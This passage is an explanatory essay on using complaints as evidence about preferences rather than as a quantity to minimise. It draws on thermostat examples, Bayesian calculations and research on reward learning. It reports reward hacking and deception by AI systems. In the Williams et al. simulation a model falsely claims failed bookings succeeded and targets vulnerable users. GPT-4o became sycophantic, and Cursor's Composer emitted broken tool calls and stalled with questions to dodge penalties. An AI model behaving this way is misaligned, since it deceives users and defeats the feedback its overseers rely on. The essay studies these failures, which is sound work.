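# Treating complaints as evidence about preferences rather than as the quantity to minimise

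## Two ways to use a complaint

Many automated systems collect objections from the people they serve. A reader flags a post as false, a chatbot user presses thumbs-down, a resident reports a broken street light, or a worker pushes a robot's arm off its path. Each is a complaint in the broad sense that a person signals an objection to what a system did.

Designers can have a system use complaints in two ways. Under feedback as target, they train or run the system to optimise the feedback itself, for instance by minimising the number of complaints. Under feedback as evidence, the system uses each complaint to update its estimate of what people want, then acts on that estimate. The two approaches often produce the same behaviour, since the obvious way to stop complaints is to fix what people complain about. The difference matters when stopping the complaints is easier than fixing the problem,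 and when a complaint deserves no response.

Suppose every tenant in a building has a button marked "too cold", and the owner programs the heating controller to keep the number of presses as low as possible. On a cold morning, the controller may heat all the rooms, as the owner intended. It may also learn which tenants use the button and heat only their rooms, because tenants who are cold but don't press it add nothing to the count. If it can control the buttons, it can also slow or disconnect them, lowering the count, even to zero, without using any fuel.

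Building operators already do some of this by hand. *Predicting the frequency of hot and cold complaints in buildings*, a study from the controls manufacturer Johnson Controls, models complaint rates so that an operator can weigh the energy saved by uncomfortable conditions against the service calls they provoke. This calculation leaves out discomfort that nobody reports. Other operators try to reduce the calls directly. ACHR News (2003), a trade magazine for heating and cooling contractors, asked its readers whether they had ever installed a dummy thermostat, one not connected to the heating, and 51 of the 70 who answered said yes. One of them, Langless, wrote that occupants called every morning for more heat and every afternoon for less. The maintenance staff found the system holding within a degree or two of its setting and mounted a dummy beside the real thermostat, after which "our service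 calls disappeared."

Perhaps nobody lost anything there, since the occupants may have wanted a sense of control more than a different temperature. But in the same article Dan Int-Hout, an engineer at a maker of air diffusers, warns that badly chosen or badly installed diffusers can leave the air colder at the ankles than at the neck. Women then complain and men don't, he says, because more of the women wear nylons instead of heavy socks. He tests for this by dangling a cheap thermometer near the floor. A dummy thermostat might have reduced those complaints too, without fixing the cold air.

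Training can produce similar shortcuts in software. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the user wants a ticket and the booking tool fails. Simulated users tended to mark the assistant down for mentioning the error, and over training the model came to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another set-up, modelled on therapy conversations, the model learned to recognise users who would reward harmful encouragement and gave it to them while treating the rest normally, even when those users were only 2% of the population. These experiments show that ordinary training on ratings can teach a model to hide faults and to treat people differently according to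 how they rate, though simulated users can't show how often this happens in deployed products.

### Reading the complaint with Bayes' rule

The controller could instead be designed to keep tenants as comfortable as it can, using the button to learn what they want. A tenant's preference is latent, meaning that the controller never observes it directly. In this example, the preference is simply whether the room is too cold for the tenant. A thermometer helps but isn't enough to determine this, because the temperature people find comfortable varies from person to person and from day to day.

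Before anyone presses the button, the controller gives "too cold" a probability of 0.2. To learn from the button, it also needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely a complaint is in each possible situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses the term for a closely related problem. It assumes a formula for how a designer with a given true goal would write an imperfect goal for a robot, then works backwards from the written goal to infer the true one.

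Suppose the tenant complains with probability 0.6 when the room is too cold and 0.05 when it is fine. (These numbers are stipulations; designers often derive such probabilities by treating a complaint as a choice the person makes.) Bayes' rule then gives, after a complaint:

P(too cold | complaint) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

The same rule applies to a day without a complaint:

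P(too cold | silence) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 0.10

A complaint multiplies the odds that something is wrong by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a complaint is when something is wrong than when nothing is. For this tenant the ratio is 0.6 / 0.05, or 12. The prior odds of "too cold" are 1 to 4, so a complaint raises them to 3 to 1, which is the probability of 0.75 given above.

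A second tenant complains with probability 0.9 whether or not the room is cold. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the controller's estimate stays at 0.2 whether or not this tenant complains. Discounting a complaint means letting it move the estimate little or not at all because its likelihood ratio is near 1. A high complaint rate alone is not a reason to discount. A tenant who complains on 90% of cold days and 5% of fine ones complains more often than the first tenant, and those complaints are more informative.

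The effect of silence has to be calculated separately, because it can differ between two tenants whose complaints are equally strong evidence. A reticent tenant might complain with probability 0.06 when cold and 0.005 when fine. The ratio is again 12, so a complaint again raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.75, but a silent day only lowers it to 0.19.

| Tenant | Complains when too cold | Complains when fine | Likelihood ratio of a complaint | P(too cold) after a complaint | P(too cold) after silence |
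|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Constant complainer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reticent | 0.06 | 0.005 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Anyone, with the button removed | 0 | 0 | none | none | 0.20 |

Real occupants look more like the reticent tenant. Federspiel's 1998 paper, *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings*, analysed the complaint logs of 690 buildings with 23,500 occupants. At one site in Texas, about 7,500 people made 2,323 complaints of heat or cold in twelve months, roughly one for every three people. Federspiel cautioned that people who complain are presumably dissatisfied but that those who don't may be dissatisfied too, whereas a controller that counts complaints treats every silent tenant as a success.

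Current research on building control uses feedback in both ways. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) treats a low number of manual overrides as a sign that its system adapts to occupants, though it also reports that temperatures stayed in the desired range, which is a better check. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use yes-or-no preference feedback, together with conditions such as the outdoor temperature, to estimate occupants' utility, which nobody can measure directly. Over two simulated months, their controller improved that utility by up to 23% against a baseline. Fewer complaints alone would not have raised this score.

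### What happens when the button goes

A controller that minimises complaints does best by disconnecting the button. With the responsive tenant, the expected rate is 0.16 complaints a day if the controller does nothing. Heating makes the room comfortable and cuts the rate to 0.05, but disconnecting the button cuts it to zero and saves the fuel. With the constant complainer, heating doesn't change the rate, so only disconnecting the button reduces it.

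The controller that infers preferences gains nothing by removing the button. Without a button, no one can complain whether the room is cold or not, so silence carries no information and the estimate stays at 0.2.

That loss increases expected discomfort. Suppose leaving a cold room unheated causes 10 units of discomfort and heating a room that was fine causes 5. Without a button, the expected discomfort is 0.8 × 5 = 4 if the controller heats the room and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it doesn't, so it leaves the heat off. With the responsive tenant's button, the controller heats only after a complaint. It sometimes heats a room that was fine (0.04 × 5 = 0.2) and sometimes misses a cold tenant who didn't complain (0.08 × 10 = 0.8). The total expected discomfort is 1, half of what it is without the button.

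This is an instance of a general theorem. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing is never worse in expectation than choosing without it. An agent with the observation can pick the best act for each possible result, and one of its options is to pick the same act every time, which is all that an agent without the observation can do. The two agents do equally well in expectation when the same act is best whatever the result, as with the constant complainer.

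The theorem assumes that the observation is free, but complaints seldom are. Langless's staff had to answer every call, and even a well-intentioned controller might give up a button that costs more to service than its information is worth. The expectation in the theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities, so if the observation model is wrong, more complaints can make the decisions worse.

A subtler failure can occur even when designers intend a system to treat feedback as evidence. If the inferring controller disconnects the button but keeps interpreting silence with the old observation model, it treats each silent day as evidence that the room is probably fine, even though silence is now certain whether or not the room is cold. It estimates the chance of cold at 0.095 and its expected loss at 0.95. Because it expects a loss of 1.0 with a working button, it judges disconnecting the button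 to be slightly better. The true expected loss after disconnection is 2.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Wireheading is an agent's tampering with its own reward signal. They describe an agent that uses the reward signal to infer the true utility function and ranks its actions by the beliefs it will hold afterwards. Without further constraints, that agent values every action exactly as a plain reward-maximiser would, so it has the same incentive to tamper.

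Their remedy is to restrict the agent to actions after which its forecast of the signal agrees with what its beliefs about utility imply. In the heating example, this rules out cutting the wire, because the controller would then forecast silence with probability 1 while its observation model implies 0.84. Equivalently, the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the prior. With a working button, the average is 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095 = 0.2, which matches the prior. With a cut wire and the old model it is 0.095, so the controller can predict before observing the signal that its estimate will fall. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where a person's belief should change when they see what is inside, not when they decide to look. Their proof covers one action and one reward, and they leave open how to build beliefs that meet this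 condition in a realistic system.

A system can also rig the answer without tampering with hardware, by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends, and who finds it easier to succeed in banking than in medicine. Asking either parent is informative if they agree, but if the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can decide the answer by choosing which parent to ask. A heating controller that can pick which tenant to poll is in the same position. In their analysis, the learning process is safe if it is "uninfluenceable", meaning that the goal being learned depends only on facts outside the agent's control. They liken this kind of learning to Bayesian updating.

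### Four kinds of complaint one might ignore

The main attraction of the evidence approach is that it allows complaints to be discounted, and people have different reasons for wanting to do this. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi separated a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from the true preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was calm. He also excluded some preferences, such as sadism and envy, even if they were true preferences. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback can also mislead because some people rate strategically to push a system towards harm. Together these sources suggest four kinds of complaint, and a heating controller could receive all four.

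Some complaints are mistaken about the facts. For example, a tenant might report that the boiler has failed when someone has left a window open on the stairs. The complaint is still good evidence that the tenant is cold, and dismissing it entirely would lose that information.

Some complaints are dishonest. A tenant who wants a rent reduction might report being cold every evening to build a record. These complaints depend on the dispute rather than the temperature, so their likelihood ratio is near 1, and a controller with good data can detect this. That finding may not last, because if complaints on mild nights stop working, the tenant can save them for cold ones.

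Other complaints express momentary displeasure at something the person would endorse on reflection. The tenants agreed to turn the heating down at night to save money, and at six in the morning one of them is cold and presses the button. Her complaint is accurate, but at noon she would still choose the night setting. How much the complaint should count depends on whether the controller is estimating her wish at six or her considered view. Harsanyi would choose the considered view, but he insists that the final test must be the person's own preferences. If a controller is free to overrule what people say in favour of preferences that nobody has observed, it can dismiss almost any complaint.

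The last kind of complaint is a sincere request for something the system should refuse, as when a tenant wants a neighbour's radiator off out of spite. Spite doesn't weaken a complaint as evidence the way mistakes, lies and passing moods do. Hardly anyone would make that request without wanting it, so the likelihood ratio is high, and a better observation model only strengthens the inference that the tenant wants the radiator off. Bayes' rule therefore gives no grounds for refusal. Those have to come from the rule that turns preferences into actions, which settles whose preferences count and within what limits.

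The questions to ask about any system that handles complaints are therefore whether it can learn which ones to ignore, what information it learns from, and what happens when its model is wrong. The constant complainer shows why the information matters. If a tenant complains on nine days out of ten, she may be someone who complains whatever the temperature, or her radiator may be broken and her room cold every day. The controller's log looks the same either way. Federspiel attributed most hot and cold complaints to faults and poor control, not to people preferring different temperatures, so the broken radiator is a serious possibility.

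Machine-learning researchers meet the same difficulty with likes and clicks. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training a model of user preferences on noisy feedback, assumes a small set of clean labels to calibrate against, because the error rates in such feedback generally can't be identified from the feedback alone. In the building, a technician with a thermometer could supply the equivalent. Such outside information is an anchor, meaning that it fixes how the other signals should be interpreted. An assumption can also serve as an anchor, but it may be false. If the controller assumes that the tenant complains regardless of the temperature, it will leave her in a cold room all winter, and no number of further complaints will change its estimate. The complaint-minimising controller might at least have tried fixing the radiator, since that would have reduced the number of complaints.

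## ChatGPT and Cursor: training on user dissatisfaction

Some companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI products directly on their users' reactions. The model produces a response, the training system gives it a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If a thumbs-down lowers the reward, the company is training the model to receive fewer of them, which makes the feedback itself the target. The training never estimates what the user wanted, so it discounts a mistaken complaint only if somebody designs the reward to do so.

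### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday, based on early usage and user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

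OpenAI already combined several rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

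Changes that look harmless separately can do this together. To take invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.125. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.075, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

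Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, found no serious problem with the update, but none of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same data it had just added to the reward. A model trained to please raters should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good.

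Outside those ratings, the main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported a sharper disagreement. According to the Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

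After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks by its own staff and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes give the company more information besides ratings, but it still has to decide what to do when that information conflicts with the ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

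OpenAI also proposed to change which user reactions it counts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they spent, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

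Return visits are a weak check on sycophancy. They had reportedly persuaded the company to overrule its tone team, and a user harmed by the chatbot may return often. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated copy of the Times investigation, one of the first signs of trouble was a run of emails to OpenAI's leaders in March from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A system that detects problems only through complaints would have counted these users as successes.

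### What Meta measured

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its rewards, but Meta has for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a response. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would, then used its predictions as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety, whose weights were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

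| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the chatbot began to end conversations early. In some exchanges, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

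The predictions of hearts were accurate. Across ten earlier models not trained on these predictions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. The problem was using a heart as a measure of the response it was attached to. A heart on a farewell may show that the user enjoyed the conversation, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the farewell itself. A system that treated hearts as evidence would need an observation model that included where in the conversation the heart came.

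Another team at Meta limited its use of such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. The team found that users seldom give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but do react to the concrete answer that follows, so a reward model trained on thumbs scores long answers above questions. It can also score the latest response highly because the user was satisfied with earlier turns. The team judged these signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and instead used them to help rank candidate responses for the training data. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of responses.

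This is closer to treating reactions as evidence, since other information limits their influence. But the team's overall goal was to increase engagement, which is a measure of user behaviour, so achieving that doesn't show that users got what they wanted.

### The simulation that came first

Williams and colleagues had produced more extreme behaviour in simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They used 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation: therapy, booking a ticket, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

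The model learned to target 2% of therapy users, whom the researchers had given backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It still learned to target them when the researchers removed any statement that these users were gullible.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, with the model trained with 2% of such users scoring about the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot in the booking task from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it then learned to talk users out of the trip, which was harder to detect.

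The models are now old and small, and the simulated ratings were the study's main weakness. The events of 2025 partly address that weakness. Meta's live tests showed that training on real reactions can teach a chatbot to exploit them, and OpenAI's account makes it likely that real ratings pushed ChatGPT towards validating harmful impulses. Neither company reported that its model had singled out susceptible people, so the evidence for targeting individuals still comes from simulation. In Meta's test the Love rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but those are kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user.

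### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026 the company described a system that retrains Composer on its users' responses several times a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
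2. Cursor's data systems collect billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from these sessions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm uses the rewards to calculate an adjustment to all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
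5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards mainly reflect the version that received them. If Cursor trained a new version on reactions to a much older one, the training would be more likely to reinforce some behavior past the point where it helped.

Cursor had first used this approach on Tab, its autocomplete feature. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified version of the reward in which a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers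 accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

Tab shows that training on rejections can give people something they want. It worked because Cursor had decided in advance what reward the model should get for making no suggestion, which is often the right choice for autocomplete. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug usually wants an attempt.

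For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these A/B results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first row matters most for judging the method. Dissatisfied messages could fall because the work improved or because users had fewer occasions to object. It is also hard to tell which messages express dissatisfaction, a problem researchers study separately in chat logs. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work, but it isn't conclusive, because they also leave bad code in place when they haven't noticed the fault. The gains are modest, and Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error, but both measures improved.

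### Learning to avoid the bad score

During this training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor's system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to produce a broken call when a task was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward.

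Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call earns 0, so training favours it on this task and any other where failure is more likely than success.

Discarding uninformative data is often sensible. When the heating controller has no button, the absence of complaints leaves its estimate unchanged. A system estimating whether Composer had done its job could likewise ignore the absence of a complaint after a broken call. Its estimate would still be that the task wasn't done, and breaking the call would bring no benefit. Cursor's system had only a reward and no such estimate. The absence of a complaint counted as zero, which was better than the likely reward for attempting the task.

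Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call now earns −1, so the honest attempt at −0.6 becomes the better choice. The fix changed, by hand, what a missing complaint was taken to mean. Cursor's engineers already knew that a broken call was a failure and wrote this into the reward, rather than having Composer infer it from its users. They could do so safely because software can recognise an invalid call without relying on anyone's opinion.

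The second failure was harder to correct. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote couldn't lower its score, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, and penalising every question, as they had penalised every broken call, would have discouraged the useful ones too. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a change the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the details.

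Meta's chatbots had the opposite problem from Cursor's Composer and asked too few questions. Users rarely reward a question with a heart or a thumbs-up, so training on approval made questions rarer, while Cursor's reward penalized bad edits but not questions and so made them more common. Neither reward measured whether the user needed to be asked. The simulated booking assistant that talked people out of their trips avoided negative feedback much as Composer did, since a user who gives up on a trip never learns that the booking failed.

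### How far real users help

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended work, is a bigger risk when the model trains on a live product, because the measurement can go wrong in more places. But they argue that it is also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, a model that hacks its reward simply gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real programmers need their code to work, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

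Much of this is right. Cursor found and fixed both faults, and its measured outcomes improved. Within three days, ChatGPT's wider user base also revealed a problem that OpenAI's offline tests had missed. Short cycles also help, because a company that can replace a model in five hours can limit how long a bad version stays in use.

The argument is weakest when the model games its reward by avoiding complaints. A programmer who gets a clarifying question instead of a bad edit may have nothing to complain about, and Cursor caught that problem by monitoring the rate of edits. Users also can't report failures they can't see, such as a failed booking that the assistant claims succeeded, and they may not want to report flattery. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, and both of Composer's failures arose where the reward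 didn't capture this.

Cursor has continued to make such repairs by hand. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions, with added rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for faults such as leaving to-do items unfinished. When the model began writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, or using no tool but the terminal, the team added further rewards. A program can check most of these behaviours directly, but it is much harder to write a check for whether ChatGPT agreed with someone because they were right.

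## Reading a complaint as a choice, and what choices cannot reveal

Cursor's engineers decided by hand what a missing complaint should mean, and the heating examples assumed how often a tenant complains. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to derive such probabilities. It treats any reaction to a robot, whether a push, an instruction or a press of the off switch, as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. The reaction is informative because the person could have done something else.

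### Options and what they stand for

A designer has to specify the set of options a person chooses from and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. Someone comparing two recorded paths has two options, and so does someone standing beside a moving robot, who can switch it off or leave it alone. The robot is learning a reward function, which scores every path it could take, so a button press has no score until the designer links it to a path.

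Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which a robot travels to a goal square with a rug in the way. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal. Suppose the person sees one path over the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal, and prefers the second. The robot can rule out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal, since both paths reach it. If the person demonstrates a path instead, she chooses from all the paths she could have shown, including some that miss the goal and some that graze the rug. One demonstration therefore also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad or dirtying the rug is good.

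Switching the robot off counts as choosing the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone counts as choosing the path it was about to finish. Both paths start the same way, so the choice is evidence only about what would have come next. Suppose the robot has two rug squares left to cross, each with a penalty of w, before it reaches a goal worth g. If the person always picks the better option, switching the robot off shows that g − 2w is below zero, so the penalty for crossing one square is more than half the value of the goal. The robot can use that estimate on other routes.

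The treatment of punishment bears most directly on complaints. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they link a reward to the path the robot took and a punishment to the path the person expected. On this reading, a thumbs-down means that an answer was worse than the user expected, even if the answer was good. A demanding user may mark down an answer that is better than one an easygoing user doesn't complain about. The system can't observe these expectations, so it has to estimate them.

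### From β to a likelihood ratio

People don't always pick the best option, so Jeon and colleagues make the probability of each option grow exponentially with its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The value is the expected reward of the behaviour the option stands for, and β is the reliability parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. The formula is much older than its use in robotics, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to McFadden's 1974 work on how consumers choose. After observing the person's choice, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function.

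A tenant can either complain, which gets her room heated, or stay silent. Heating is worth 2 to her if the room is cold and 0 if it is fine, and the effort of complaining subtracts 0.5. Complaining is therefore worth 1.5 more than silence in a cold room and 0.5 less in a fine one. With β = 2, she complains with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) = 0.95 when the room is cold and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27 when it is fine. The table uses the earlier prior of 0.2 that the room is too cold.

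| β | Complains when cold | Complains when fine | Likelihood ratio of a complaint | P(too cold) after a complaint | P(too cold) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In this model, discounting a person means assigning her a low β. Some robots estimate β separately for each correction they receive. A low β slows learning from her complaints, but learning stops only if β = 0. If the room stays in the same condition and each day's choice is independent, ten complaints in a row at β = 0.2 multiply the odds by about 6.7 and raise the estimated probability from 0.2 to 0.63.

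The burden of complaining also matters. If it rises from 0.5 to 2 while β stays at 2, the tenant complains on only half of the cold days, but the likelihood ratio of a complaint rises from 3.5 to about 28. If she enjoys complaining, so that the burden is −2, she complains almost every day and the ratio falls to 1.02, although she is as reliable as before. A designer who concludes from uninformative complaints that a person is unreliable may therefore be wrong.

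The formula is also ambiguous because β and value enter it only as a product. A careless tenant with β = 0.2 behaves exactly like a more careful one with β = 2 who cares a tenth as much about both the heat and the effort. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong β still gives the right order of a person's preferences, but it can get their strength wrong. A controller needs to know that strength to divide a limited supply of heat between two tenants.

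### When the assumed options are wrong

Jeon and colleagues warn that the set of options is often a guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the guess is wrong. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in bright packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

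A controller can make the same error when interpreting silence. If the tenant with β = 2 doesn't know that the button exists, her silence should leave the controller's estimate at 0.2, but a controller that assumes she could have complained lowers it to 0.02. The controller that disconnected its own button also made this mistake.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids containing lava. They tested five kinds of mismatch between the options a simulated person had and those the robot assumed she had, with 24 trials of each, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true options. The median loss was zero for every kind. But one kind had a mean loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 and roughly zero for the two most similar kinds, and its worst trial lost 24.7. In that kind, the person couldn't choose the best option but the robot thought she could,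 and she also had options the robot didn't know about. If she picked the less bad of two terrible paths, and the robot believed she had turned down several shorter paths with less lava, it concluded she wanted long paths through lava.

A thermostat can produce the same reversal. Suppose a tenant wants 21 degrees, but the owner has locked her dial to a range of 15 to 17, so she sets it to 17, the maximum. If the controller's model has the dial running from 17 to 24, it infers that she likes the cold, because she chose the lowest setting in that range. The controller can't detect the error from this choice, since 17 is in both ranges. A setting of 16 would have been outside the modelled range, and the controller could have fallen back on a safe default.

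Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming people have too many options, because this did slightly more good than harm when the person could in fact choose the best option. That is poor advice for interpreting silence. A designer who assumes that a cold tenant could have complained when she couldn't has also assumed too many options, and this mistake leaves the tenant without heat.

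### The tenant who complains nine days in ten

Even with the right options, we can't tell from the formula why the tenant in the earlier case complains on 90% of days. Her room may be cold every day, in which case the earlier values of 2 and 0.5 make complaining worth 1.5 to her, and β ≈ 1.5 gives the observed rate. Or the room may be fine and she may get 1.5 units of satisfaction from complaining, after the effort, which gives the same rate with the same β. She can't be choosing at random, since β = 0 would give 50%. A stranger possibility is that the room is fine, complaining takes 0.5 units of effort and gains her nothing, and she usually picks the worse option. Setting β to −4.4 then also gives 90%.

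The controller could test this by heating the room for a week. If the complaints stop, she probably was cold, and if they continue whatever the temperature, she probably gets something from complaining. Varying the conditions is often the right response to this kind of ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework of Jeon and colleagues to show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function uncertain, while feedback from several environments narrows it down. The paper also reports that emergency stops narrow down the reward function least, because each one concerns a single path at a single moment, as many complaints do.

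The experiment still assumes that a tenant doesn't consistently act against her own interest. She might stop complaining once the room is warm even though she wants it cold. The complaint record doesn't rule this out, although nobody would take the possibility seriously about an actual tenant.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this problem into a general argument. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. They then suppose the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help.

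Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and still produce that behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy a machine follows has a loss of at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

The usual scientific response would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose a tenant presses "too cold" whenever the room is below 20 degrees and at no other time. Several explanations fit:

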